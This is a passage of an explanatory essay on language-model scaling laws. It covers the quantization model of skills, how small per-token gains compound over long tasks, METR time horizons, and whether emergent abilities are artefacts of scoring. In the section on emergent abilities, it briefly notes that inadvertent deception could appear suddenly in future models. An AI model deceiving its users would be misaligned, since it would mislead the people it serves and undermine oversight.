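If a unit is 1,000 skills, the first fall brings about 400 new skills and the last brings 1.9 million. The falls are equal because the new skills in each row together apply to the same share of tokens. Each fall therefore adds equally to how often the model helps with ordinary text, but later falls add far more to the number of different things it can do, mostly through skills that are rarely needed.

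The theory can also explain why one capability arrives suddenly and another gradually. A task becomes possible suddenly if it depends on one skill, or on several skills that are used about equally often. If the frequencies of the skills vary widely, performance on the task improves gradually as the model learns them. The average loss falls equally smoothly in both cases.

The numbers depend heavily on a. Halving the reducible loss takes about 10 times as many skills if a is 0.3, but would take about 4,200 times as many if a were 0.083. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for the effect of model size on Pythia's loss, close to the one in Kaplan and colleagues' pure power law. The table therefore illustrates the pattern and is not an estimate for any real model.

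### Parity puzzles and Pythia

To show that the mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each one, a small neural network receives a string of 100 bits and must determine whether three particular bits contain an odd or an even number of ones. Each subtask uses its own three bits, and a separate set of control bits identifies the subtask. A network that uses only two of the three bits can do no better than chance. The researchers made some subtasks far more common than others, following a power law with a = 0.4.

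The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped. The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, starting with the most common. The average loss over all 500 subtasks fell smoothly as a power law, whether the researchers increased the size of the network, the amount of data or the length of training. This shows that many sudden gains can average out to a smooth curve. It is weaker evidence about language, because the researchers designed the task to have the structure their theory requires.

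The evidence from Pythia is mixed. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, as the theory predicts for a token that depends on a single skill. More often, it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that such tokens draw on many skills, each improving the prediction a little. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because enough small steps can approximate any smooth curve. They acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation, and that some of the sharp drops might be noise, because they had only one training run at each size.

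Michaud and colleagues also tried to find the skills themselves. For 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, they calculated the gradient, which shows how training on that token would adjust the model's parameters. Two tokens with similar gradients probably rely on the same parts of the model, so they clustered the tokens by this similarity. Many clusters made sense, such as one made up of numbers that continued a sequence. The theory predicted that cluster size would fall with rank as a power law with exponent -1.08, and the measured figure was -1.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the two agree. But a slope of -1.24 would mean that a is 0.24, and halving the reducible loss would then take 18 times as many skills instead of 4,200 times as many. With a measurement this imprecise, we can't infer much about how quickly the number of skills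 grows as loss falls.

The theory also makes a prediction that is easier to check. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the loss should fall as a power law in model size, with exponent a. Rare skills need more text before enough examples turn up, so the exponent for data should be lower, a/(1+a). Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants come fairly close: 0.34 for parameters implies 0.25 for data, and they reported 0.28. The corrected constants fit badly, since 0.35 implies 0.26 and the corrected figure is 0.37. This counts against the simple version of the theory, in which all skills are independent, equally large and equally valuable whenever they come up. Michaud and colleagues thought that some skills probably depend on others, and that larger networks learn more efficiently from the same data.

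*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) extends the theory and derives the same two exponents in one limiting case, so the mismatch remains. In this version, models learn many skills gradually and in parallel instead of finishing one before starting the next. A small fall in average loss could still include a large improvement in one rare skill.

### Combinations of skills

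Many tasks require several skills at once, and Arora and Goyal study how the ability to combine skills grows as the loss falls. They first address why training on ten times as much text changes what a model can do when it barely changes the total loss. They argue that most of the loss is the irreducible entropy of language, while a model's misunderstandings are in the reducible part, which shrinks much faster in relative terms. They estimate that ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data cut the reducible part roughly in half.

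They illustrate this with a sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." People understand that "they" means the councilmen. A model that gives each group a probability of one half when asked who feared violence has a loss of 0.69 nats, all of it reducible. To choose correctly, the model must combine knowledge of pronouns, of what "because" implies and of how councils and demonstrations work.

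In Arora and Goyal's theory, each short text requires a random combination of skills, and multiple-choice questions test whether the model has understood it. The model's competence at a skill is the share of questions it answers correctly on texts that use that skill. Its mistakes could fall on any texts, so low average loss does not by itself guarantee competence at most skills. Arora and Goyal use random graph theory to show that if each text combines enough skills, a small set of failed texts cannot contain a large share of the texts for many different skills. When a model fails on a tenth of the texts, their basic method proves nothing if each text uses only two skills, but gives useful bounds if each uses eight.

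The main result follows from joining texts in pairs. Suppose a model fails on 10 percent of texts, and a larger model with half the reducible loss fails on 5 percent. If a pair counts as a failure when the larger model fails on either text, that model fails on at most 10 percent of pairs. Each pair contains twice as many skills as a single text, and these can be regrouped into random pairs of skills. Any guarantee that the method gave for the smaller model on single skills therefore holds for the larger model on pairs of skills. Halving the reducible loss again extends the guarantee to sets of four skills.

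Suppose a model's reducible loss is 0.8 nats and it is reasonably competent at single skills. It becomes equally competent at pairs of skills after the loss falls by 0.4 nats, at sets of four after a further 0.2, and at sets of eight after another 0.1. With 10,000 skills there are about 50 million pairs, 4 × 10^14 sets of four and more than 10^27 sets of eight. A training text of 10^13 tokens could contain only a tiny fraction of the sets of eight, so the model would have to handle combinations it had never seen.

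*Skill-Mix* (2023) tests this ability by asking a model to write about a given topic using several named skills. GPT-4 succeeded with reasonable probability when combining five skills. The researchers estimated that, at least a third of the time, this involved a mix of skills and topic absent from its training text. This agrees with Arora and Goyal's conclusion that models can combine skills in new ways. It doesn't test their rate of one doubling for each halving of reducible loss, because that would require a series of base models with known losses.

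The rate depends on strong assumptions. Arora and Goyal assume that failures on the multiple-choice questions closely track the reducible loss, and that texts mix skills at random. Real texts don't quite do that, since a proof and a love letter need different combinations of skills. Arora and Goyal allow for separate clusters of text, such as news, science and code, but their theory can't predict how quickly the loss falls within each one. Their guarantees are lower limits, so real models may learn to combine skills sooner.

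### Looking inside the average

More recently, Wang and colleagues broke the loss down token by token across more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of text. For each token in a validation set, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss, which starts on a high plateau, drops and levels off. When they lined up the drops by their midpoints, the average shapes for web text, mathematics, code and other categories were nearly identical. The drops differed mainly in timing, with many coming early and progressively fewer later, and their times roughly followed a power law. Using only this spread of times and one shared shape, the researchers could reproduce the rate at which the average loss fell.

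In one experiment, a network was trained on artificial arithmetic problems split equally among ten levels of difficulty. It learned the easy problems first and the hard ones last, but its average loss fell almost in a straight line, without the usual power law. This suggests that the familiar smooth curve comes from the mixture of easy and hard predictions in ordinary text. In another experiment, validation loss fell 11 percent faster when training gave more weight to samples in which the loss on many tokens was due to drop during the next stretch of training.

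These results support the general picture behind the quantization model, with two reservations. Wang and colleagues fitted a single drop to each token, so their method would assign one learning time even to a token that improved in several stages, as most tokens did in Michaud and colleagues' data. The average loss may also fall less smoothly than a single power law suggests. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that improvement slows abruptly partway through training. Larger models reach a lower loss before this slowdown and improve faster after it.

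A fall in loss may also leave a model's answers unchanged. Suppose the right token is already the model's first choice and its probability rises from 0.6 to 0.9. The loss on that token falls by 0.41 nats, but the first choice stays the same. If the right token instead moves from second place with a probability of 0.45 to first place with 0.55, the loss falls by only 0.20 nats, but the first choice changes from wrong to right.

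Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, separate these effects. For every token in a text, they note the rank of the right answer in the model's list of predictions, and they split the loss into three parts:

log loss = error-entropy + self-alignment - confidence

Error-entropy is the entropy of the right token's rank. It is low when that rank is nearly always the same, which in a trained model means first place. The other two terms, confidence and self-alignment, depend on the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives the right token at each rank. Confidence is the logarithm of the sum of these means. Self-alignment measures how far their shares of that sum differ from the frequencies of the ranks.

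For example, suppose the right token ranks first 80 percent of the time, with a mean probability of 0.7, and second 20 percent of the time, with a mean probability of 0.1. The error-entropy is 0.50 nats and the self-alignment is 0.02. Confidence is ln(0.7 + 0.1), or -0.22. Adding the first two terms and subtracting confidence gives a total of 0.75 nats, allowing for rounding.

Yan and colleagues measured the three parts for 32 models whose sizes span five orders of magnitude. Only error-entropy fell consistently as a power law. It made up 80 to 90 percent of the loss in small models and a smaller share in large ones. If this holds more widely, equal falls in loss could improve the ranking of answers by different amounts in different models, depending on which part of the loss fell.

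Yan and colleagues also claim that error-entropy is what really scales, but the evidence for this is weaker. Across all 32 models, a power law explained 86 percent of the variation in error-entropy on Wikipedia text, compared with 84 percent for the ordinary loss. On C4, a collection of web pages, the figures were 90 and 87 percent. These power laws had no floor to represent irreducible loss. Yan and colleagues say the loss falls more slowly in very large models because error-entropy makes up a shrinking share of it, but an irreducible loss would produce the same slowdown.

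## How do small gains per token add up over long answers and long tasks?

Most answers are longer than one token, and a single wrong digit can spoil a page of working. If a model gives each right token a probability p, its chance of producing all n of them is p multiplied by itself n times. The loss on each token is minus ln p, so

probability of the whole answer = p^n = e^(-n × loss on the answer)

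The loss on the answer is the average log loss per token of the correct answer, given the question. It can be very different from the model's loss on general text.

The table shows this for an answer of 50 tokens. Its last column gives the expected number of right answers on a test of 1,000 such questions.

| Loss on the answer (nats per token) | Mean token probability | Chance of getting all 50 right | Right answers per 1,000 |
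|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 82% | 0.005% | 0.05 |
| 0.15 | 86% | 0.06% | 0.6 |
| 0.10 | 90% | 0.7% | 7 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 8% | 82 |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1,000 |

Each fall of 0.05 nats multiplies the chance of success by e^2.5, or about 12. On an ordinary chart of accuracy, the first two falls are barely visible, the third adds about 7 percentage points and the last adds 92. Some researchers argue that this effect fully explains many apparently sudden gains.

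The same fall in loss per token raises an answer's probability by a larger factor when the answer is longer. A fall of 0.05 nats per token makes a one-token answer 1.05 times as likely, a ten-token answer 1.65 times and a 200-token answer about 22,000 times. An improvement that looks gradual on short answers can therefore look abrupt on long ones.

### When a few tokens decide the answer

The table assumes that the loss is the same on every token. If the model samples, picking each token at random according to its probabilities, its chance of producing one exact answer depends only on the total loss. A total of 10 nats gives a 0.005 percent chance, whether the loss is spread evenly over all 50 tokens or comes entirely from two digits.

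But many questions can be answered correctly in more than one wording. Suppose that 48 of the 50 tokens are phrasing that could vary without making the answer wrong, and the other two are the digits of the result. If the phrasing accounts for 9.3 of the 10 nats and the digits for 0.7, the model gets the result right about half the time, because e^-0.7 is 0.50. Halving the loss on the phrasing would cut the average loss from 0.20 to 0.11 nats, but the model would get the result right no more often. Removing the loss on the digits would cut the average by only 0.014 nats, and the model would get the result right every time.

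How the model chooses its tokens also matters. Developers often make a model take its most probable token every time instead of sampling, and it then makes a mistake only where a wrong token ranks first. A model that gives each right token a probability of 82 percent would never make a mistake this way, since no wrong token could have more than 18 percent.

Questions also differ in difficulty. If the loss is 0.10 nats per token on every answer, the model gets 0.7 percent right. If it is zero on half the answers and 0.20 on the other half, the average is still 0.10, but the model gets 50 percent right. As loss falls, accuracy on a mixture of easy and hard questions should therefore rise more gradually than in the table.

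### From tokens to steps

The same arithmetic applies to a task with many steps, such as a calculation or a series of edits to a program. If p is now the chance of getting one step right, the number of steps H that a model can complete with 50 percent success satisfies p^H = 0.5, which gives

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

If errors are independent, a model that is 99 percent accurate per step has a 50 percent chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.5 percent accuracy, this length rises to 138 steps, and at 99.9 percent to 693. The loss per step is −ln p, where p is the accuracy per step, and the length is 0.693 divided by that loss. The same fall in loss therefore adds more steps when the loss is already low. A fall from 0.05 to 0.04 nats per step lengthens the task from 14 steps to 17, while a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 lengthens it from 35 to 69.

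*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. Raising accuracy by half a percentage point doubles H from 69 to 138 steps, and raising it by another quarter of a point doubles H again. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, had drawn a more pessimistic conclusion from the same arithmetic in a 2023 talk that included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Both arguments assume that accuracy is constant and independent from step to step, and that a model never corrects a mistake.

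### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy stays constant. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter English words with whole numbers between -99 and 99. On every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The model didn't need to plan or know any facts, so a failure meant it had carried out a simple instruction wrongly.

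Seven open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, had to give each total without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. With a steady accuracy of 99 percent per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Falling below 50 percent by turn 15 implies an average accuracy of about 95.5 percent per turn. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, although their accuracy on the first turn hardly differed.

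Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the conversation history at a rate they chose and measured accuracy at turn 100. Some of the decline came from the length of the conversation alone, because smaller models did worse at turn 100 even after a history without errors. The rest came from the errors, because models were more likely to make another mistake when more of their earlier answers were wrong.

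Increasing model size largely fixed the first problem but not the second. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history but still got worse after one containing errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this follows from pretraining, which teaches a model to produce the most likely continuation of a text. Someone who has made ten addition errors will probably make more, so a good predictor should expect them.

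By contrast, the Qwen3 reasoning models, which are trained to think before answering, kept the same accuracy even when every earlier total was wrong. That may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to succeed at tasks rather than to continue the text, or because their earlier reasoning was no longer in their context.

In a last test, Sinha and colleagues gave each model many words at once and searched for the longest list it could add with at least 80 percent success. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to 99.99 percent accuracy per step and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 99.81 percent. A test of single additions would barely distinguish the two, but GPT-5 could add a list 18 times as long. The task is artificial, though, and a model can split a sum into parts, which many real tasks don't allow.

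### The time horizon and the half-life

Real work doesn't come in countable steps, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Wijk and colleagues (2025) define a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of the tasks it completes with a 50 percent success rate. They estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizons of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

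In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein gives examples of the tasks. Deciding which of a few files probably holds a password takes a person seconds, and GPT-2 could do it. Writing a short script to process a table of data takes minutes, and repairing a neural network with scrambled components takes about eight hours. METR times people with relevant expertise because it wants to measure a task's length separately from the specialist knowledge involved. Rein suggests that one way to think of length is as the number of actions a task requires.

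Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the formula for steps also explains these results. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. If T is the agent's 50 percent horizon, then

probability of completing a task of length t = 0.5^(t/T)

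T is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50 percent chance of finishing one day's work has a 25 percent chance of finishing two days' work.

Ord laid such curves over METR's charts for six agents. He judged that they fitted about as well as METR's own curves, which use two parameters instead of one, but he made no formal comparison. Under the model, the 80 percent horizon is 0.32 times the 50 percent horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 percent horizon was 59 minutes, so its 80 percent horizon would be 19 minutes, compared with the 15 that METR measured. The model fitted human results less well. People succeeded on about 50 percent of tasks that took an hour and a half, which implies 6 percent at 12 hours, but their actual success rate there was still above 20 percent.

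Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that METR's latest update, published in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a human working week, with a doubling about every 3.6 months. If Ord's model held and a working week is 40 hours, the chance of failure per minute would have fallen from 0.63 percent for o3 to 0.03 percent. A drop of 0.6 percentage points per minute would therefore have raised the horizon from about two hours to a working week.

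### Does the failure rate stay constant?

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate change as a task goes on:

probability of completing a task of length t = e^(-(t/λ)^κ)

Here λ sets the timescale and κ sets the shape. When κ is 1, the curve is the same as Ord's. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, with leading models between 0.6 and 0.9 and people at about 0.37. Taken at face value, this means an agent becomes less likely to fail once it has got through the start of a task.

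Ord gave up the constant rate for this reason in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. With κ at 0.6, doubling the length of a task lowers success from 50 percent to 35 percent, whereas a constant rate would lower it to 25 percent. But success on shorter tasks is lower than under a constant rate, so the 80 percent horizon shrinks to 0.15 times the 50 percent horizon.

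The data don't show which curve is right. METR's own formula, a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, fitted better than the Weibull for seven of Hamilton's 14 models and worse for the other seven. METR (2026) also found that the two curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fit about equally well. Yet Ord notes that the 99 percent horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's, so neither estimate is a safe guide for anyone who needs a very reliable agent.

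Even the 50 percent horizon depends on the shape of the curve. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better. A few failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve, which lengthened the estimated horizon. The suite also had few very long tasks, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95 percent interval for the same model as 5.3 to 66 hours. The rate at which horizons grow is more certain than their lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

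A falling curve over many tasks doesn't show what happens within one task, either. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 100 minutes on the rest. It completes 56 percent of 20-minute tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, it would complete 31 percent of 40-minute tasks (0.56 squared), but it completes 41 percent because most of its successes are on the easier kind. The failure rate appears to decline even though it is constant within every task. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves like those fitted to METR's data are compatible with a constant failure rate within each task, and even with a rising one.

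Zhao then tested the early steps of long tasks directly. Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model, had to work through a chain of calculations, multiplying each result by one number from a list and adding another. The short version had 24 steps, and the long version had the same 24 steps followed by 24 more. The model got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. That works out to an average accuracy per step of 99.4 percent in the short version and 98.6 percent in the long one.

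Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. The second half of the long version also went much worse than the first, which lowered the chance of completing all 48 steps by about 50 percentage points. When Zhao set the second half as a new problem, starting from the correct intermediate value, the error rate returned to that of a short task. So the chance p of getting a step right can fall as the number of steps n grows, and then p^n with a fixed p overestimates success on long tasks. The experiments cover two small models and one kind of puzzle, so they don't show that agents doing real work behave this way.

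An extra minute of human time may not always add the same difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, find that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily beyond that. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

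### Repaired errors and the loss of the base model

The formula assumes that every error is fatal, but an agent can correct some of its errors, as a programmer does when a typing mistake makes a program fail. If a model makes an error on 1 percent of steps but notices and repairs nine errors in ten, only 0.1 percent of steps do lasting damage. It then has a 50 percent chance of completing a task of 693 steps, instead of 69. Better checking may therefore extend the length of task a model can complete as much as a large gain in accuracy would.

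Putting a published pretraining loss into the formula doesn't give a model's success rate at tasks. OpenAI's unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 nats per token on the company's code. For 50 tokens, the formula gives a probability of about one in eight quadrillion. That is the chance of reproducing one programmer's code word for word, but many other programs might work just as well.

Accuracy per step can also change a lot while the pretraining loss stays the same. In Sinha and colleagues' adding test, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps when it answered directly, but DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained from the same base model, completed more than 100.

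## Are sudden gains an artefact of how answers are scored?

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They measured size by parameter count or training compute. Scores for such an ability stay close to random guessing up to some size and then rise well above it. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores does not predict the rise.

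They gathered dozens of examples from earlier papers. Some are few-shot tasks, and others are techniques, such as writing out intermediate steps, that help large models but not small ones. The table gives a selection. LaMDA and PaLM are Google models.

| Ability | Smallest model that showed it | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
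| Answering questions truthfully (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion |
| Doing better at word problems by writing out steps | LaMDA | 68 billion |
| Doing better at eight-digit addition by writing out steps, after fine-tuning | LaMDA | 40 million |

The word-meaning task shows why the list worried people who forecast AI. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and Brown and colleagues suspected that its basic design was the cause. PaLM, with much the same design and three times as many parameters, then succeeded. If failure by one of the largest models is such weak evidence about the next one, a dangerous ability could arrive just as unexpectedly. Wei and colleagues mention inadvertent deception and producing harmful content as behaviours that might appear only in future models.

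"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" concedes that an ability does not always appear at the same model size. The 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM scored above chance on 14 tasks where LaMDA, with 137 billion parameters, and GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not, perhaps because Google had trained PaLM on better data.

### Two claims about scoring

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from the researcher's choice of score, mainly because all-or-nothing scores make steady improvement look sudden. It adds that many tests have too few questions to detect the low success rates of small models, so these models appear to have no ability.

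To see both effects, suppose a model must give a five-digit answer, with one token per digit, and has the same independent chance of getting each digit right.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance of a fully right answer | Chance of no right answers on a 100-question test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.03% | 97% |
| 40% | 3 | 1% | 36% |
| 60% | 2 | 8% | 0.03% |
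| 80% | 1 | 33% | almost 0 |
| 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |

The model in each row gets one more digit right, on average, than the model in the row above, but most of the gain in fully correct answers comes in the last two steps. The last column shows why the size of the test matters. The second model succeeds about 30 times as often as the first, but both would score zero on a 100-question test about a third of the time.

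Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that exact match, which marks an answer correct only if it matches the reference character for character, "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". On all six tasks they checked from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, the log loss on the right answers improved among small models whose scores stayed flat. They still thought scoring was at best part of the explanation, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice questions, which have no long answer in which errors could build up.

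Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold. Suppose four successive models give the right one of two options a probability of 0.40, 0.48, 0.52 and 0.60. The usual score depends only on which option ranks first, so it goes 0, 0, 1, 1. The Brier score, here the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the right option, goes 0.36, 0.27, 0.23, 0.16, without a jump.

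### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

To test their main claim, Schaeffer and colleagues had four models of the GPT-3 family, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. When they scored the answers by accuracy, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped as model size increased. When they scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to get the right answer, performance improved gradually. Because the answers were identical, only the scoring could explain the difference.

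Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, object that several of the new curves are still irregular. They also point out that Schaeffer and colleagues describe the match with their formula only as qualitative and give no error bounds or statistical test. Four models are also too few to settle whether a curve is smooth. The largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next, and most of the gain in accuracy comes between those two. Schaeffer and colleagues also list testing too few large models as a cause of apparent jumps.

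Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang that avoids the shortage of models. Sun and Wang examined two sets of open models, 1,186 in one and 4,569 in the other, on twelve benchmarks, and found no sharp transition with size on any of them. This is only weak evidence for the sceptics, because if each family of models has its own threshold, pooling many families would make sharp jumps look gradual.

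A more basic objection is that edit distance may measure the wrong thing. Berti and colleagues give the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724. An answer of 2724 is one edit away from correct, but it is off by 7,000. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* defends partial credit with the example of 100 plus 278, where 376 seems a much better answer than −9.34. Partial credit is reasonable here, but edit distance is a poor way to assign it, because 376 and 978 are both one digit away from the correct answer, 378. A falling edit distance shows that models get more digits right, but it is weaker evidence that they are getting better at addition.

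Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper, defended the original scoring by arguing that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. For most users he is correct. Someone who pays an invoice gains nothing from a total with four of its five digits right, and a program that is nearly right may not run. The philosopher Havlík makes a related point in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), that a different score does not change the fact that the model has gained the ability. But neither argument refutes the main claim, which is about how the ability grows. A model can get better at addition in many small steps and still become useful for it quite suddenly.

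### Which scores show jumps?

If jumps came from the models, Schaeffer and colleagues reasoned, they should appear under any sensible score. So they surveyed BIG-Bench, whose tasks use 39 preferred scores between them. For each combination of task, score and model family, they lined up the models by size and computed

emergence score = (highest result − lowest result) / (square root of the median squared step between neighbouring sizes)

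The sign is negative if the best result came from a smaller model than the worst result did. At most 5 of the 39 scores showed possible emergence. They also checked a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had labelled by hand. Those abilities appeared under only 4 scores, and more than 92 percent of them appeared under two, multiple-choice grading and exact match.

Berti and colleagues think the survey's threshold for emergence was too high. By their account, a combination counted as emergent only if its emergence score exceeded 100, and they would also consider scores between 20 and 100. Their example is four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent. The last step looks like a jump, yet the emergence score is only 85 divided by 10, or 8.5, which is below even their wider range. Models that score 0, 0.5, 1 and 90 percent would get 90 divided by 0.5, or 180. A flat start therefore raises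 the score about as much as a large leap does, and the formula can miss a real jump that follows a slow climb.

This objection does not affect the 92 percent, which comes from the labels made by hand. But what that figure shows depends on how many tasks use the two scores. If most tasks do, most jumps would appear under them even if the choice of score made no difference. Better evidence comes from tasks where the same models can be scored in two ways. Schaeffer and colleagues found tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped, switched to the Brier score, and saw the jumps disappear. Berti and colleagues count three such tasks, a small number to support a general conclusion.

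Wei and colleagues had also tried partial credit, with the opposite result. On three BIG-Bench tasks that ask for written answers, the jumps remained under every available score, including BLEU and ROUGE, which reward overlap with a reference answer. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that these two scores also change sharply. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the shares of matching single words, pairs, triples and runs of four, so an answer with no matching run of four gets zero no matter how many of its words are right. In simulations, a small rise in the error rate per token made both scores fall steeply. This argument works for BLEU and ROUGE but does not cover BLEURT, which Wei and colleagues also used and which relies on a trained model to judge the answer. Later researchers have reported thresholds under the Brier score as well.

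BIG-Bench also offers many chances to find a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues count at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which makes some 88,000 combinations. A few of these would probably look like breakthroughs by chance alone.

### Jumps made on purpose

In their third test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to produce sudden jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any. One of these networks was an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. As they made the network larger, its average error on small photographs fell smoothly. But when they counted an image as rebuilt only if its error was below a fixed cutoff, the share of rebuilt images rose sharply at a certain network size.

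The researchers got the same effect with networks that classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose gradually as the networks got larger. But when the researchers gave credit only if a network classified every character in a group correctly, an ability seemed to appear suddenly.

These experiments show that scoring alone can produce a convincing jump, but not how many of the jumps in language models arose this way. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some abilities may really appear abruptly while others only seem to. They call the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues a very interesting hypothesis. In that model, language models learn skills in indivisible pieces.

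### Success rates too small to see

The claim about small tests does not depend on the claim about scores. Even if only fully right answers count, small models may sometimes give them, but too rarely for a small test to detect. A model that fails all 100 questions on a test could still have a true success rate of up to about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic questions and kept accuracy as the score, every GPT-3 model did better than chance, and accuracy rose with size roughly as their formula predicted. Berti and colleagues object to the chart's logarithmic vertical axis. On such an axis, a rise from 10 to 100 percent takes up as much space as a rise from 0.1 to 1 percent, so a large practical gain can look like one more even step. They are right that the gain has not "evaporated", the word Schaeffer and colleagues use. But a logarithmic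 axis is a sensible choice for checking whether small models had some ability all along, and the small GPT-3 models did.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measured much lower success rates without writing new questions. Their method, PassUntil, repeatedly samples and checks answers to the same question until one or two pass. The estimated success rate is the number of passes divided by the number of attempts. If the second pass comes on attempt 40,000, the estimate is 2 in 40,000, or 0.005 percent. To limit computation, they gave up after about 100,000 attempts.

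They trained two series of models, from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and found success rates of around one in 100,000 that rose steadily with size. To explain the shape of the rise, they assumed that the loss on every token of the right answer falls toward zero as the same power of model size N. The total loss on the answer is then c/N^α, and since a probability is e raised to minus the total loss,

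success rate = e^(-c/N^α)

For example, suppose the total loss starts at 9.2 nats and halves with every tenfold increase in size. The success rate then goes from 0.01 percent to 1, 10 and 32 percent. The logarithm of the total loss falls in a straight line against the logarithm of size, so it is easy to extrapolate even though the success rates look irregular.

Hu and colleagues fitted such lines to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the results of a model 1.6 times the size of the largest of these. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, they predicted a success rate of 5.987 percent and measured 5.990 percent. This was the best of four predictions made with a separate curve for each question. The other three missed by about 2, 3 and 19 percent of the true value. The extrapolation was short, so it doesn't show that the method would have predicted PaLM's success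 from GPT-3's failure.

PassUntil also needs tasks on which guessing almost never works, which rules out multiple choice. Even with open answers, a model that tries 100,000 times can succeed by luck, so Hu and colleagues removed titles that are common words, such as "It", from a task of naming films from emoji. For anyone who can't check the answers, a success rate of one in 100,000 is useful only as a sign of what larger models may do.

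### A smooth measure may not be a predictable one

Hu and colleagues accept the claim about small tests but reject the claim about scores. They argue that a continuous score gives too little information about the result people want to know. For instance, a log loss of 1.0 on the right answer does not by itself imply any particular accuracy.

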